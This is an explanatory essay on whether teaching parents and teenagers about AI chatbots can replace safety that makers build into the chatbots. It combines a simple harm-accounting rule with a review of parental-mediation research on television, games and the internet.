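# How much user education can substitute for safety built into AI systems

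## What would it mean for education to replace built-in safety?

People can protect themselves from the harm an AI product may do by learning how it works and where it goes wrong. If the user is a child, parents can talk with them about it, set household rules, or switch on the controls that the company offers. The company can also design the product to protect people even if nobody at home has done any of this. How far families' efforts can replace the company's depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "replace" means. The question comes up most often with children and chatbots.

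*Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) begins with a teenage girl lying awake at 2 a.m., worrying about a friend. Suppose she is 14 and tells a chatbot on her phone about the worry. Over some weeks, the chats grow longer, and she tells it things she tells nobody else.

The girl could remember that the chatbot makes mistakes and tends to agree with her, stop chatting at midnight, or talk to a person she trusts. Her parent could ask what she uses it for, keep phones out of bedrooms at night, try the chatbot with her, read the chat log, or turn on any available controls. The maker could estimate her age and give her a teenager's version without her asking, train the model to answer talk of self-harm with a crisis line, or block open-ended conversation for anyone under 18. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, took that last step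 in 2025. In 2026 it announced further measures to steer users who express thoughts of suicide towards mental health resources, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

Everything the girl and the parent do is a user-side measure, which protects only if the user or a parent learns, decides or does something. Built-in safety is protection that the maker puts into the product, and it works without any action by the user or parent. Public health researchers make a similar distinction. *Development and application of the Demands for Population Health Interventions (Depth) framework* uses "agentic demand" to mean the actions that people and organisations must take before a measure can have its effect. Agentic demand probably comes in degrees.

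Parental controls show why it matters how much a safety measure depends on the user. The maker writes the software, but a parent has to learn that the controls exist, find them, switch them on and keep them working when the child gets a new phone or opens a second account. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) groups them with filters and blocking software as tools parents use to enforce limits automatically. Because someone still has to decide to start that enforcement, much depends on the default, the setting that applies when nobody changes anything. A night-time cut-off that a company switches on for every teenage account is built-in safety, but the same cut-off is a user-side measure if the company ships it switched off.

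Education is the part of the user's side that involves teaching. A typical example is *Lets Talk About Generative AI* (2025), a guide from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI). It explains how teenagers use these systems and provides discussion questions and a checklist for parent and teenager to work through together. Such guides and lessons try to build AI literacy, the knowledge and skill to understand, use and judge AI systems.

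### What parents can do with a medium

Researchers call what parents do to manage their children's media use and its effects parental mediation, and their vocabulary for it comes from television. *Developing a scale to assess three styles of television mediation* (1999) used telephone interviews with 519 Dutch parents and a statistical analysis of their answers to identify three styles. Active mediation is talking with a child about media to explain, question or advise. Restrictive mediation is setting rules on time, content or activities. Co-use is using the medium with the child, which is called co-viewing when the medium is television.

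This work produced CcaM's *Television Mediation Scale*, a questionnaire with five questions for each style. In 2002, Nikken and Jansz asked 536 pairs of parents and children similar questions about games and found much the same three groups, as reported in *Parental mediation of children's video game playing*. The evidence on chatbots is newer and more limited. Zhang, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Families' Use and Mediation of Generative AI*, interviewed 12 families about ChatGPT. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, only 139 of them from parenting forums. Gupta, Kiyohara and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI Companions Together*, had parents and teenagers aged 13 to 15 try Character.AI together.

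| | Television | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active mediation | Explain a character's motives | Point out the bad things in a game | Explain that the chatbot can be fun but makes mistakes |
| Restrictive mediation | Set viewing hours | Ban certain games | Allow fifteen minutes a day, or delete the app |
| Co-use | Watch a programme that both enjoy | Play together | Pick a character and write the messages together |

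The styles are less distinct than a table makes them look. In the survey by Nikken and Jansz, parents' answers grouped "explaining what happens in games" with discussion, while children's answers grouped it with the rules. The chatbot studies also needed a fourth category, supervision, for parents who read chat logs or keep the computer in a shared room. Berkane and colleagues count a parent who watches a session to catch problems as supervising, since co-use requires the parent to take part. Co-use is also not protective by definition, because the television questions about it cover only whether parent and child watch and laugh together, and a family could do both often without the child becoming any safer.

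### Three claims about education

People who praise education as a safety measure may have any of three claims in mind, and each calls for a different comparison.

Education helps if children whose families receive it come to less harm than they would have without it, while the product stays the same. For the 14-year-old, one test is to compare her weeks with the chatbot before and after a good talk with her parent. A better test is to compare many girls like her, some whose parents got the guide and some whose parents did not.

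Education adds to built-in safety if it prevents harm that the maker's protections do not. Adams, Mytton and colleagues think the two might even strengthen each other, in *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable* (2016). Their example is folic acid, a vitamin that women need around conception. If millers add it to flour and the change gets wide publicity, women may pay more attention to leaflets about supplements.

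Education can fully replace built-in safety if an unprotected product with user education leads to no more harm than the protected product would. This is a harder test than whether education helps, which only compares education with doing nothing. A programme can therefore reduce harm substantially and still not be a full substitute. Substitution can also be partial, with education preventing a quarter or half of the harm that built-in protection would have prevented, so the useful question is usually how much education can substitute.

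### An accounting rule

Answering that takes some way of putting a lesson and a default on one scale. A simple rule does it:

share of harm removed = reach × correct use × effect when used

Reach is the share of families or accounts that a measure gets to. Correct use is the share of those reached who use the measure as intended. The effect when used is the proportional reduction in harm among those who use it as intended. Uptake is reach multiplied by correct use, which gives the share of families or users who adopt the measure.

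Health researchers have used closely related rules for years. *Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs* (Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues, 2006) scores a programme's impact on individuals by multiplying its reach by its effectiveness. *How to use the RE-AIM framework to evaluate public health interventions* (Healthcare Economist, 2024) defines impact as reach times efficacy, a formula it credits to Abrams and colleagues in 1996, and effectiveness as implementation times efficacy. Substituting this definition of effectiveness into the 2006 formula gives reach times implementation times efficacy, and those three factors correspond to the terms above.

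The middle term is easy to forget, and it can greatly reduce the benefit of education. Adams and colleagues point out that before a leaflet about folic acid can help, a woman must see it, read it, understand it, buy the supplement and take it. If a fifth of the women dropped out at each step, as they assume for illustration, about 33 in 100 would remain after all five. Fortified flour requires only that people keep eating bread. Co-use of a chatbot is demanding in the same way as the leaflet. Of the 16 families who joined the four-week study by Gupta and colleagues, which paid them $25 a week, five withdrew for lack of time.

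Correct use is also hard to measure. Parents in the games survey rated their rule-setting at 2.14 on a scale from 1 to 3, while their children rated it at 1.86. Nikken and Jansz saw no reason to think the parents' ratings were more accurate.

This example applies the rule to invented numbers. Suppose an education campaign reaches 40% of families, half of those practise what it teaches, and the practice cuts harm by 30%. The campaign removes 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6% of all harm. Now suppose a protective default covers 90% of accounts, perhaps missing children who gave an adult's age. Nobody has to do anything, so correct use is 100%. If the effect is again 30%, the default removes 0.90 × 1 × 0.30 = 0.27, or 27% of all harm.

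In this example, education alone removes 6% of the harm, less than a quarter of the 27% that the default removes. If the two work independently, together they leave 0.94 × 0.73 = 0.686 of the harm, so adding education to the default removes about four more percentage points. Better lessons alone could not match the default, because only 20% of families practise them, and even perfect protection for those families would remove only 20% of the harm (assuming it is spread evenly). The campaign would also have to reach more homes or ask less of them.

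If the default cut harm by less than about 7% where it applied, the result would reverse, and the same campaign would prevent more harm than the default. A reliable comparison therefore needs real figures for the uptake of parental controls and for how reliably chatbot safeguards work with teenagers, because the figures used here are invented.

### Who gets the protection

An average reach of 40% can include large differences between families. In this example, the campaign reaches 60% of families in one group and 20% in a second group of equal size. Children in the second group start with twice the risk, with 20 in 1,000 coming to harm compared with 10 in 1,000 in the first. The default covers 90% of accounts in both groups, and the other numbers are unchanged.

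| Children harmed per 1,000 (invented) | First group | Second group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Education | 9.1 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| Default | 7.3 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

Education makes both groups safer but widens the gap between them. It also removes 5% of the harm overall, rather than the 6% first calculated, because it mostly reaches children who were already at lower risk. The default narrows the difference from 10 to 7.3 per 1,000, but children in the second group still face twice the risk. Measured by the ratio, then, the default does nothing for equality. This is a known problem, and *Equity Impact Assessment of Interventions to Promote Physical Activity among Older Adults* deals with it by calculating both the difference and the ratio.

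The unequal reach is also invented, but the pattern is plausible. *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries* (Hayre, Canning and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 systematic reviews and found that measures requiring little of individuals reduced inequity most consistently. Educational and behavioural programmes could widen it unless their designers tailored them to disadvantaged groups. This evidence concerns matters such as smoking, diet and housing, so it is only a reason to check for the same pattern with chatbots.

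### What the rule leaves out

The rule measures harm but not benefit. In the Reddit posts that Berkane and colleagues studied, 27% of posts from teenagers' forums mentioned comfort or company as a benefit of AI companions, compared with 5% of posts from parenting forums. A ban that ended the 14-year-old's late-night chats would score well under the rule even if she had nobody else to talk to. The same objection applies whether her parent or the company imposes the ban.

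The rule also counts harm prevented on one product as harm prevented overall, but a girl shut out of one chatbot can open another. If a third of the harm that the default seemed to remove turned up on products without such a default, the 27% would shrink to 18%. Household rules can fail in the same way, for example if she uses a friend's phone. A habit of doubting what chatbots say could in principle carry over from one product to the next, and the rule doesn't account for this advantage of education.

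The effect on people who use a measure is also an average. A conversation about chatbots may help a great deal in a family that talks easily but do little, or some harm, in one that does not, and a default may suit a 17-year-old worse than a 13-year-old. Glasgow and colleagues try to account for this by subtracting points when a programme attracts or benefits some groups more than others. In their hypothetical example, a health department must choose between telephone counselling for smokers, with 80% taking part and an effect size of 0.20, and intensive group sessions, with 25% and 0.65. Multiplying participation by effect size gives both about 0.16. After the deductions, the group sessions score 0.078 and the telephone counselling 0.03. But clinics would find the telephone programme much easier to adopt and deliver, and the department would probably choose it once that was counted too.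 Glasgow and colleagues concede that nobody can prove multiplication is the best way to combine such scores.

Finally, education and built-in safety do not always protect against the same harms. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia have since opposed its plan to sell users' data, which Giella reports includes children's data. Parents cannot retrieve chat logs that a company already holds by talking to their children. But a parent can notice that a 14-year-old has fallen out with her friend and ask her about it, which a default setting will not do.

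## Does it help when parents discuss or restrict television and games?

The invented education campaign cut harm by 30% in the families that practised what it taught. A real figure has to come from studies of what happens to children when their parents talk about media or set rules. Researchers have studied this longest for television and video games, mostly out of concern that children who watch a lot of violence may become more aggressive.

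For decades, researchers rarely studied this question. *Mapping Parental Mediation and Making Connections with Media Literacy* (Mendoza, 2007) reports that less than 2% of the research on media influence on children from 1950 to 1999 looked at parental mediation or co-viewing, compared with nearly 7% from 2000 to 2003.

An early survey found most of the pattern that later work would find. In *Identifying and explaining the relationship between parental mediation and children's aggression*, Nathanson (1999) questioned 394 parents and children from the second to the sixth grade, roughly ages 7 to 12. Children whose parents discussed violent television or restricted it had weaker aggressive tendencies. Children whose parents simply watched it with them had stronger ones, at least for the kind of aggression that television prompts. Mediation might work by changing how children regard violent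 television. Children whose parents stepped in either thought it less important or paid it less attention, and those children were in turn less inclined to aggression.

### What the questionnaires measure

Most of the evidence since then comes from questionnaires, so a finding about "active mediation" is a finding about answers to a few questions. In *The parental media mediation context of young children's media use*, Piotrowski (2017) built on the 1999 Dutch television scale to survey the parents of 934 children aged 3 to 8. Piotrowski measured restriction by asking how often parents forbid violent programmes or films. For active mediation, Piotrowski asked how often parents tell the child that something on screen is wrong, and also about encouragement, for example "How often do you encourage your child to play an educational computer game?" Piotrowski left out co-viewing because earlier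 findings on it were inconsistent.

Active mediation includes both criticising a fight scene and recommending a spelling game. Mendoza's examples include "That's not real", "What do you think will happen next?" and, about a character on the screen, "He sure is cool". On a questionnaire that measures only how often parents talk about programmes, a father who cheers the hero's punches can get the same score as a mother who objects to them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Parental Mediation of Media Effects*, parents who like television tend to praise it and parents who dislike it tend to criticise it, so a single score for "talking" may combine opposing effects that partly cancel out.

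### How strong is the connection?

Collier, Coyne and colleagues (2016), in *Does Parental Mediation of Media Influence Child Outcomes*, combined 57 studies in three meta-analyses, one for each type of mediation. (A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies.) They looked at four outcomes: how much children use media, aggression, substance use and sexual behaviour. Their averages are correlations (r), which run from -1 to 1. A negative correlation means that children whose parents did more of the mediation scored lower, which is what parents usually want for all four outcomes.

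| Mediation and outcome | r | Variation accounted for | In the higher-scoring half, per 100 children with more mediation | Per 100 with less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive, all outcomes | -.06 | 0.4% | 47 | 53 |
| Co-viewing, all outcomes | +.09 | 0.8% | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| Active, aggression | -.08 | 0.6% | 46 | 54 |
| Active, sexual behaviour | -.06 | 0.4% | 47 | 53 |
| Active, substance use | -.11 | 1.2% | 44.5 | 55.5 |

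Squaring r gives the share of the variation between children that is linearly associated with the variation between parents. For aggression and active mediation (how much parents discuss media with their children), that share is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, or about 0.6%.

However, squaring a correlation can make a useful effect look like nothing. *Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (Anderson and colleagues, 2003) notes that a correlation of .20 between violent media and aggression accounts for only 4% of the variation in aggression, but also amounts to moving the odds from 50/50 to 60/40, and that few other factors account for much more. The last two columns of the table apply the same conversion. Among children whose parents discuss media more, 46 in 100 would be in the more aggressive half of all children, compared with 54 in 100 of the rest. The conversion treats both measures as two-way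 splits, and the gap would usually be smaller with finely graded scores.

If the parents' talk causes that whole gap, which is a generous assumption, it puts about 15% fewer children in the more aggressive half (46 instead of 54). That is half the effect assumed for the invented campaign. It is also small compared with the harm that talking is meant to prevent. Anderson and colleagues put the correlation between media violence and aggression at between .18 and .38, at least twice the correlation for parents' talk. Other researchers doubt that media violence causes aggression at all. If they are right, parents have little of this harm to prevent.

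The plus sign for co-viewing may arise because one of the four outcomes is media use, and families who often watch together probably watch more. This explanation is simpler than supposing that watching with a child does harm. Mendoza adds that parents with a favourable view of violent television co-view more often, and that a child may take a parent's silence while watching as approval.

Active mediation had no significant overall association with the four outcomes, although it was associated with lower levels of three of them. The likely reason is the fourth outcome, media use. Talking with children about programmes doesn't limit how much they watch, so including viewing time in the average weakens the overall association.

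### Why two reviews point in different directions

Chen and Shi (2019), in *Reducing Harm From Media*, pooled 122 correlations from 52 studies with 74,159 participants. They analyzed time spent on media separately from what they call media-related risks. Restriction did better than active mediation at reducing time, but active mediation and co-use both did better than restriction at reducing risks.

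The two reviews agree more about restriction and discussion than they appear to. Collier and colleagues' overall figures favour restriction because they combine screen time with behaviour. For aggression and substance use taken separately, their correlations for active mediation (discussion) are at least as large as the overall one for restriction. Both reviews support similar advice for parents, which is to use rules to cut hours and conversation to deal with what the child sees.

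The two reviews do conflict over co-use, which is associated with worse outcomes in the 2016 review and with fewer risks in the 2019 one. The outcomes in the 2016 review, such as drinking or hitting someone, are things a child does, while the media-related risks in the 2019 review can also be things a child encounters. Co-use also covers different activities. Playing a game together usually involves talking and helping, while co-viewing, as many television researchers define it, means watching without discussion. Chen and Shi found that the effects of active and restrictive mediation varied with the child's age, the type of risk, the medium and the culture, so two reviews of different mixtures of studies can get different averages without either being wrong.

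Chen and Shi used pooled correlations to describe how "effective" each strategy is, but parents' rules can correlate with children's behaviour even if the rules have no effect.

### Parents respond to children too

Parents have little reason to forbid violent games to a child who has never asked for one. If parents make rules because an aggressive child likes such games, rules will be more common among aggressive children, and a survey will make the rules look useless or harmful even if they help a bit. This is reverse causation. It can also make parents' explanations look more effective than they are, because calm children are easier to reason with and their parents may explain more.

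Parents also differ in their attitude to television, which Mendoza finds is the most consistent predictor of mediation. Parents who dislike violent programmes restrict and criticise them more, but they presumably also watch fewer of them in the living room and may handle quarrels differently. Either difference could make their children less aggressive, even without any rules.

### When an adult comments on the violence

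An experiment avoids much of this problem, because the researcher decides which children hear the comments. Ohio State University's *Restricting TV Viewing At Home May Only Lead Teens To Watch Favorite* (2003) describes one in which Nathanson and Yang showed 103 children aged 5 to 12 a five-minute cut of a children's programme. Three superheroes use violence against enemies, and the story treats the violence as justified. During four ten-second pauses, a researcher watching with the children commented on the programme, much as a parent might.

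Some of the comments were statements, for example that people in real life do not behave like the characters. Younger children who heard these liked the programme less, but older children liked it more. When the researcher asked the older children questions about the violence, their liking fell slightly. Nathanson's explanation is that older children find statements condescending, while questions let them form their own view.

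That experiment measured what children thought of a programme, on a questionnaire they filled in straight afterwards. Whether comments change behaviour is a harder question, and the results are patchy. Nathanson and Cantor (2000), in *Reducing the aggression-promoting effect of violent cartoons by increasing children's fictional involvement*, tried to get 351 children from the second to the sixth grade more involved with the victim in a cartoon. As Fikkers, Piotrowski and Valkenburg (2017), in *A matter of style*, summarise the results, this reduced aggression only among boys. They list several other experiments with equally partial success:

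- In 1968, Hicks found that comments reduced children's aggression only if the adult who had made them was in the room while the researchers observed the children.
- In 1973, Grusec found a reduction among 10-year-olds but not among 5-year-olds.
- In 1985, Mattern and Lindholm tested mothers' comments with preschool children and found a reduction only among boys.
- In 2004, Nathanson found no reduction in aggressive behaviour at all, although the comments did affect what children knew and thought about violent television.

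These results don't consistently show which children benefit. Grusec's comments worked with the older children, while Nathanson and Yang's statements worked with the younger ones and backfired with the older, perhaps because the two experiments measured different things. Some of these partial successes may also be luck, since looking separately at boys and girls, at two age groups, and with and without an adult present gives researchers several chances to find a reduction. Hicks's result may mean that children learned what that adult disapproved of and behaved accordingly only while the adult was there. That is discouraging for a parent hoping to influence what a child does at a friend's house.

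The most consistent finding is that talking with children changes their views more readily than their behaviour. Fikkers and colleagues note the same gap in a meta-analysis by Jeong, Cho and Hwang, in which media literacy lessons affected knowledge more than behaviour. The review *Media and Violence* (2003) covers longer media literacy courses, some of which changed attitudes to media violence, though only a few affected aggressive behaviour. Changing a child's views may therefore remove most of the harm when the harm is a false belief, but it is only a first step towards stopping a child from hitting others.

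In these experiments, an experimenter makes a few remarks during one short programme, whereas a parent may make similar remarks for ten years, and the child has reasons to care what the parent thinks. Fikkers (2016) argues in a doctoral thesis, *A different(ial) perspective*, that a single session is therefore a poor test of something that works slowly, if it works at all. Repetition could just as well make things worse, since nobody has established how often a parent can comment before a teenager stops listening.

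### Rules, reasons and the forbidden fruit

Rules are harder to test in a laboratory, so the evidence on them comes mainly from surveys, some of which suggest that rules backfire. In a second study that Ohio State University describes, Nathanson asked 159 college students about their high-school years and separately surveyed 138 of their parents. Students whose parents had restricted violent or sexual programmes felt less warmly towards their parents and reported watching more of those programmes with friends.

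The likely mechanism is what psychologists call reactance, the urge to win back a threatened freedom. *Restrictive mediation and unintended effects* (2015), a study of American adolescents, found that reactance entirely accounted for the link between parents' rules and watching the forbidden material with friends. Causation may have run the other way for Nathanson's students, however, since the teenagers keenest on such programmes would have given their parents the most reason to forbid them.

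If reactance is the problem, the way parents present a rule should matter. Researchers call parents autonomy-supportive if they give reasons and take the child's view seriously, controlling if they get angry or threaten punishment, and inconsistent if they forbid a programme and then give in a few days later.

Fikkers and colleagues tested this idea in 516 Dutch families, each with at least two children aged 10 to 14. In the autumn of 2012, 1,029 children filled in a questionnaire at home, and 942 of them repeated it a year later. The children rated how well statements about each style of rule-making described their parents. One statement for the controlling style was "My parents would get angry if I still wanted to watch those shows." The children also reported how many hours a week they spent on violent programmes and games (just under five on average) and how often they hit, kicked, threatened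 or swore at other children when angry.

The thesis gives the correlations for the 942 children who took part in both years.

| Parents' style, as the child sees it | Violent media, 2012 | Aggression, 2012 | Aggression, 2013 | Change in aggression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with reasons | -.31 | -.15 | -.14 | -.01 |
| Rules with anger or threats | .00 | .17 | .12 | -.07 |
| Inconsistent rules | .27 | .24 | .20 | -.03 |
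| Discussion that invites the child's view | -.15 | -.13 | -.12 | -.01 |
| Discussion that ignores the child's view | -.01 | .14 | .09 | -.04 |

The first two columns fit the theory well. Children whose parents explained their rules spent less time on violent media and were less aggressive, and children with inconsistent parents did worse on both. Parents' anger and threats were associated with more aggression but not with any difference in viewing. In *Managing positive and negative media effects among adolescents*, Meeus, Beyens and colleagues (2018) later found a similar pattern among 475 Flemish teenagers. Those whose parents explained their restrictions saw less antisocial content and behaved less antisocially.

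But a child's behaviour may also affect the parents' style. A boy who hits people when he is angry probably also fights about the television, and parents who have that fight every evening may end up shouting or giving in. The child's sex matters too, because boys in the Dutch study were more aggressive than girls (r = .34) and reported fewer explained rules (r = -.16). Multiplying these correlations gives about -.05, so the difference between boys and girls alone could produce nearly a third of the -.17 correlation that Fikkers and colleagues found between explained rules and aggression in the full sample. Their main analysis allowed for sex, and the effect they had proposed, in which explained rules reduce violent media use and so reduce aggression, then had a standardised size of only -.02.

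### What happened over the year

The Dutch study is especially useful because it included a second questionnaire a year later. If explaining a rule makes children less aggressive, the children of parents who explain should improve relative to others over the year, but the correlation between explained rules and change in aggression is close to zero. Explained rules in 2012 do correlate with lower aggression in 2013 (-.14), but the same children were already less aggressive in 2012 by almost exactly the same margin. Without the 2012 aggression scores, the 2013 correlation could be reported as evidence that explained rules predict better behaviour a year later. Fikkers and colleagues found that none of the three styles of restriction predicted a change in violent viewing or, through it, in aggression.

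They raise the same doubt about an earlier American study by Gentile and colleagues. Children whose parents monitored their media more saw less violence and were less aggressive six months later. But the researchers did not account for how aggressive the children were at the start, so nobody can tell whether the monitoring changed anything.

Discussion did no better in the Dutch families. Unlike a rule against watching, it leaves the child exposed to the violence, but the parent's comments are supposed to weaken the effect. In 2012 children who saw more violence were more aggressive, and this connection was just as strong in families that talked a lot, however the parents talked. Meeus and colleagues also found that discussion left the connection between antisocial content and antisocial behaviour unchanged. It did strengthen the connection between prosocial content, such as characters helping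 each other, and helpful behaviour, so parents may be better at drawing attention to good examples than at weakening the effect of bad ones.

Parents may make a difference that the Dutch study missed. Children who dropped out after the first year had reported more exposure to violent media and more aggression than the others, so the study lost some of those with the most room to improve. The year between the two questionnaires may also have been too long. Parents of 12-year-olds often renegotiate rules, and Fikkers and colleagues suggest that an effect lasting a few months could have appeared and faded in that time.

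Changes in aggression are also hard to interpret because children with an unusually high score one year tend to score lower the next, and low scorers tend to rise. In the Dutch data, aggression in 2012 and the change that followed correlate at -.41. This accounts for the odd finding that parents' anger and threats went with a slight fall in aggression. Children of controlling parents started out more aggressive (a correlation of .17), and .17 × -.41 is about -.07. The same effect makes explaining look less helpful, because children whose parents explain started out less aggressive and were more likely to rise.

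Comparing children who began equally aggressive removes the drift. Fikkers and colleagues treat subtracting one year's score from the next as equivalent, but it is equivalent only if the analysis also includes the starting score. A rough calculation from the thesis's correlations, including one of .59 between aggression in the two years, gives about -.05 for explained rules and +.06 for inconsistent ones, without adjusting for sex. Both are tiny and in the direction the theory predicts. The Dutch study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit over a year, but it could easily have missed a benefit as small as the averages in Collier and colleagues' review.

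Other long-term research is no clearer. Fikkers and colleagues cite a study by Padilla-Walker, Coyne and Collier that found no link between restriction and aggression two years later. The study did find that active mediation was linked to less aggression, through greater sympathy and self-control in the child.

### Whose account of the family?

Parents and children often disagree about what happens at home. Nikken and Jansz, for example, found that parents reported more rules about games than their children did. Piotrowski relied entirely on reports from parents, who may want to look conscientious. Fikkers and colleagues relied entirely on reports from children, which makes sense for reactance, since that depends on how a rule feels to the child. But a 13-year-old who is furious with everyone may describe both their parents and their own behaviour in the worst light, and the two answers will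 then correlate whatever the parents actually do.

Careless or mistaken answers have the opposite effect and pull correlations towards zero, so the true correlations may be stronger than the published ones. But even if poor measurement had halved the correlation between active mediation and aggression, the true figure would be -.16 instead of the published -.08, which would still account for less than 3% of the variation in aggression.

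### A small average can hide large effects

An average of -.08 could reflect very different effects across families rather than a small benefit in each. The average would be -.08 if the correlation were -.40 in one family in five and zero in the other four, or if it were -.30 in half of families and +.14 in the other half. In the second case, advising every parent to talk more could do harm in half of homes. Nathanson and Yang's experiment shows that such a split is realistic, because identical statements put younger children off a programme and made older ones keener on it.

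Piotrowski gives a clear example from a study with Fikkers and Valkenburg, which tested whether violent media affect teenagers by changing how much they think their friends approve of aggression. Across the whole sample, the researchers found no connection between media violence and aggression. But among teenagers who saw their friends as aggressive, violent media predicted more aggression through this perceived approval, and among the rest it predicted less.

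The effect of parents' guidance may vary in the same way. Fikkers and colleagues ask whether discussion helps only the children most vulnerable to violent media, who may be a small group. An average over a thousand mostly peaceable Dutch children would barely show such a benefit. The typical child in their study scored 1.64 for aggression on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), which left little aggression to prevent. To find a benefit limited to the most vulnerable, researchers would need to identify those children beforehand and recruit enough of them. They would also need more than two questionnaires, and Fikkers and colleagues recommend at least three within a year.

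## Do the same methods work for the internet and social media?

Parents could supervise television more easily than they can supervise a phone. The television usually stood in a shared room, where everyone saw the same programme. Children take their phones to school and to bed, and even a parent on the same sofa may not know what is on the screen. The internet also lets other people talk with children, which television did not, so a stranger in a chat room can ask a 12-year-old for a photograph.

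Children may also know the medium better than their parents. A father can criticise a film without knowing how a camera works, but he will struggle to help his daughter with the privacy settings of an app he has never opened. However, Livingstone, Ólafsson and colleagues point out in *Maximizing opportunities and minimizing risks for children online* (2017) that some parents are more skilled than their children.

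The three styles from television research did not fit the internet well. When Livingstone and Helsper analysed a 2005 survey of British 9- to 19-year-olds, they could not separate active mediation from co-use. Two people at one computer talk because they have to decide where to click, whereas a family can watch a film in silence.

### Five strategies that shrink to two

EU Kids Online, a research network that surveyed families in 25 European countries, replaced the three styles with five strategies: active mediation of internet use, active mediation of internet safety, restrictive mediation, technical controls and monitoring. In early 2015, Livingstone and colleagues tested them on 6,400 parents of children aged 6 to 14, recruiting 800 from online panels in each of eight countries: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They also asked about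 child-initiated support, meaning whether children came to their parents for help.

They then ran a factor analysis, which groups answers that tend to rise and fall together. It produced two groups, which accounted for 65% of the variation. The last two columns of the table show how closely each strategy is associated with each group, on a scale from -1 to 1.

| Strategy | Example | Average score (0 to 5) | Enabling | Restrictive |
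|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active mediation of use | Talk about what the child does online | 3.17 | .77 | .28 |
| Active mediation of safety | Explain why a website is inappropriate | 3.38 | .78 | -.22 |
| Technical controls | Block some types of website | 2.54 | .68 | .07 |
| Monitoring | Check the child's messages afterwards | 2.58 | .79 | -.07 |
| Restrictive mediation | Forbid chat rooms | 2.5 | .14 | .91 |
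| Child-initiated support | The child asks how to act online | 3.33 | .57 | -.54 |

The parents who used filters and checked messages were mostly the same parents who talked and explained, even though filters and checks look restrictive. Livingstone and colleagues call this cluster enabling mediation because they think these parents are making the internet safe enough to encourage their children to use it. Another possible explanation is that some parents do more of everything.

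"Restrictive" here covers only whether the child may do each of 17 activities freely, with permission, or never. The question about rules on how long or when the child may go online counts toward technical controls instead, because its answers correlated better with those. A parent who enforces a strict phone bedtime therefore scores as enabling.

Other researchers may not find the same two groups. According to *Are Confident Parents Really Aware of Children's Online Risks?*, nobody has yet confirmed the split across countries, and a review of ten questionnaires by Kuldas and colleagues found no consistent support for any particular number of groups. Some researchers now sort parents by their whole pattern of behaviour instead. For example, *Exploring parental mediation trajectories and their associations with mental health and autonomy* (2025) tracks how such patterns change as teenagers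 in Italian-speaking Switzerland grow up.

### More opportunities and more risks

Livingstone and colleagues also asked how often each child did 17 online activities that they counted as opportunities, such as schoolwork or watching videos. They asked whether, as far as the parent knew, the child had encountered any of ten risks in the past year, including violent images, hurtful treatment and hidden advertising. They then used a regression to estimate how the totals for opportunities and risks varied with the parents' approach, controlling for the child's age and sex, the skills of parent and child, the parent's education and worries, and the country.

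The table shows the predicted score for opportunities, then for risks. Scores are in standard deviations from the average child, so a risk score of +0.42 puts a child above about two-thirds of the others. Low, medium and high are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

| Opportunities / risks | Low restriction | Medium restriction | High restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low enabling | +0.13 / +0.04 | -0.20 / -0.14 | -0.53 / -0.31 |
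| Medium enabling | +0.38 / +0.23 | -0.03 / 0.00 | -0.44 / -0.24 |
| High enabling | +0.62 / +0.42 | +0.13 / +0.13 | -0.35 / -0.16 |

More enabling mediation is associated with more opportunities and more risks, and more restriction with fewer of both. No combination of the two gives children above-average opportunities with below-average risks. Children whose parents do a lot of enabling and a medium amount of restricting score +0.13 on opportunities. Children whose parents do little of either have the same score and meet slightly fewer risks. Livingstone and colleagues conclude that their results give little reason to recommend mixing rules with encouragement, though this is common advice. By contrast, a 2008 American survey by Rosen, Cheever and Carrier found the fewest online risks among teenagers whose parents were both warm and strict.

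However, some of the pattern comes from the questions themselves. The activities that count as opportunities overlap with those that parents could forbid, so a parent who bans video clips will naturally report that the child seldom watches them. The lower opportunity score therefore largely reflects children following their parents' rules.

The link between enabling mediation and risk has a similar flaw. The enabling score is based partly on whether the child has ever told the parent about something disturbing online, and on how often the parent helps when something online has bothered the child. Parents whose children have never met anything unpleasant online can hardly score points on either question. Parents who check messages and encourage their children to confide in them will also hear about insults that other parents miss, so the survey would show more trouble for their children even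 if those children met no more of it than others.

When Livingstone and colleagues added the two kinds of mediation to their regression, the share of variation in risk it explained rose from 14% to 20%. That six-point increase is far larger than the roughly 0.6% of variation in aggression that discussion accounted for in the television and games research. But in this study the same parent reported both the mediation and the risks, which alone can make the two sets of answers agree.

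The differences between countries hint that parents may mediate less where government policy is stronger, but eight countries are too few to settle the question. Swedish and Dutch parents did the least mediation of either kind, and a 2014 comparison by O'Neill found that their countries had the most rigorous internet safety policies. Italian parents did a lot of both kinds, and Italy's policies ranked among the weakest. But Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom had both strong policies and active parents, and Dutch parents reported more risks than British parents after allowing for other differences.

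### Meeting a risk is not the same as coming to harm

The survey counts a child who sees a violent picture and is unharmed the same as one who sees it and sleeps badly for a month. The survey also gives hidden advertising the same weight as cruelty from other children.

The harm a child suffers depends on how many risky encounters the child has and how likely each one is to cause harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enabling mediation increases the number of risky encounters by 20% but makes each one 30% less likely to cause harm. Total harm would fall by 16% (1.20 × 0.70 = 0.84), even though a survey that counted only encounters would make the approach look harmful. If each encounter were only 10% less likely to cause harm, total harm would rise by 8% (1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08).

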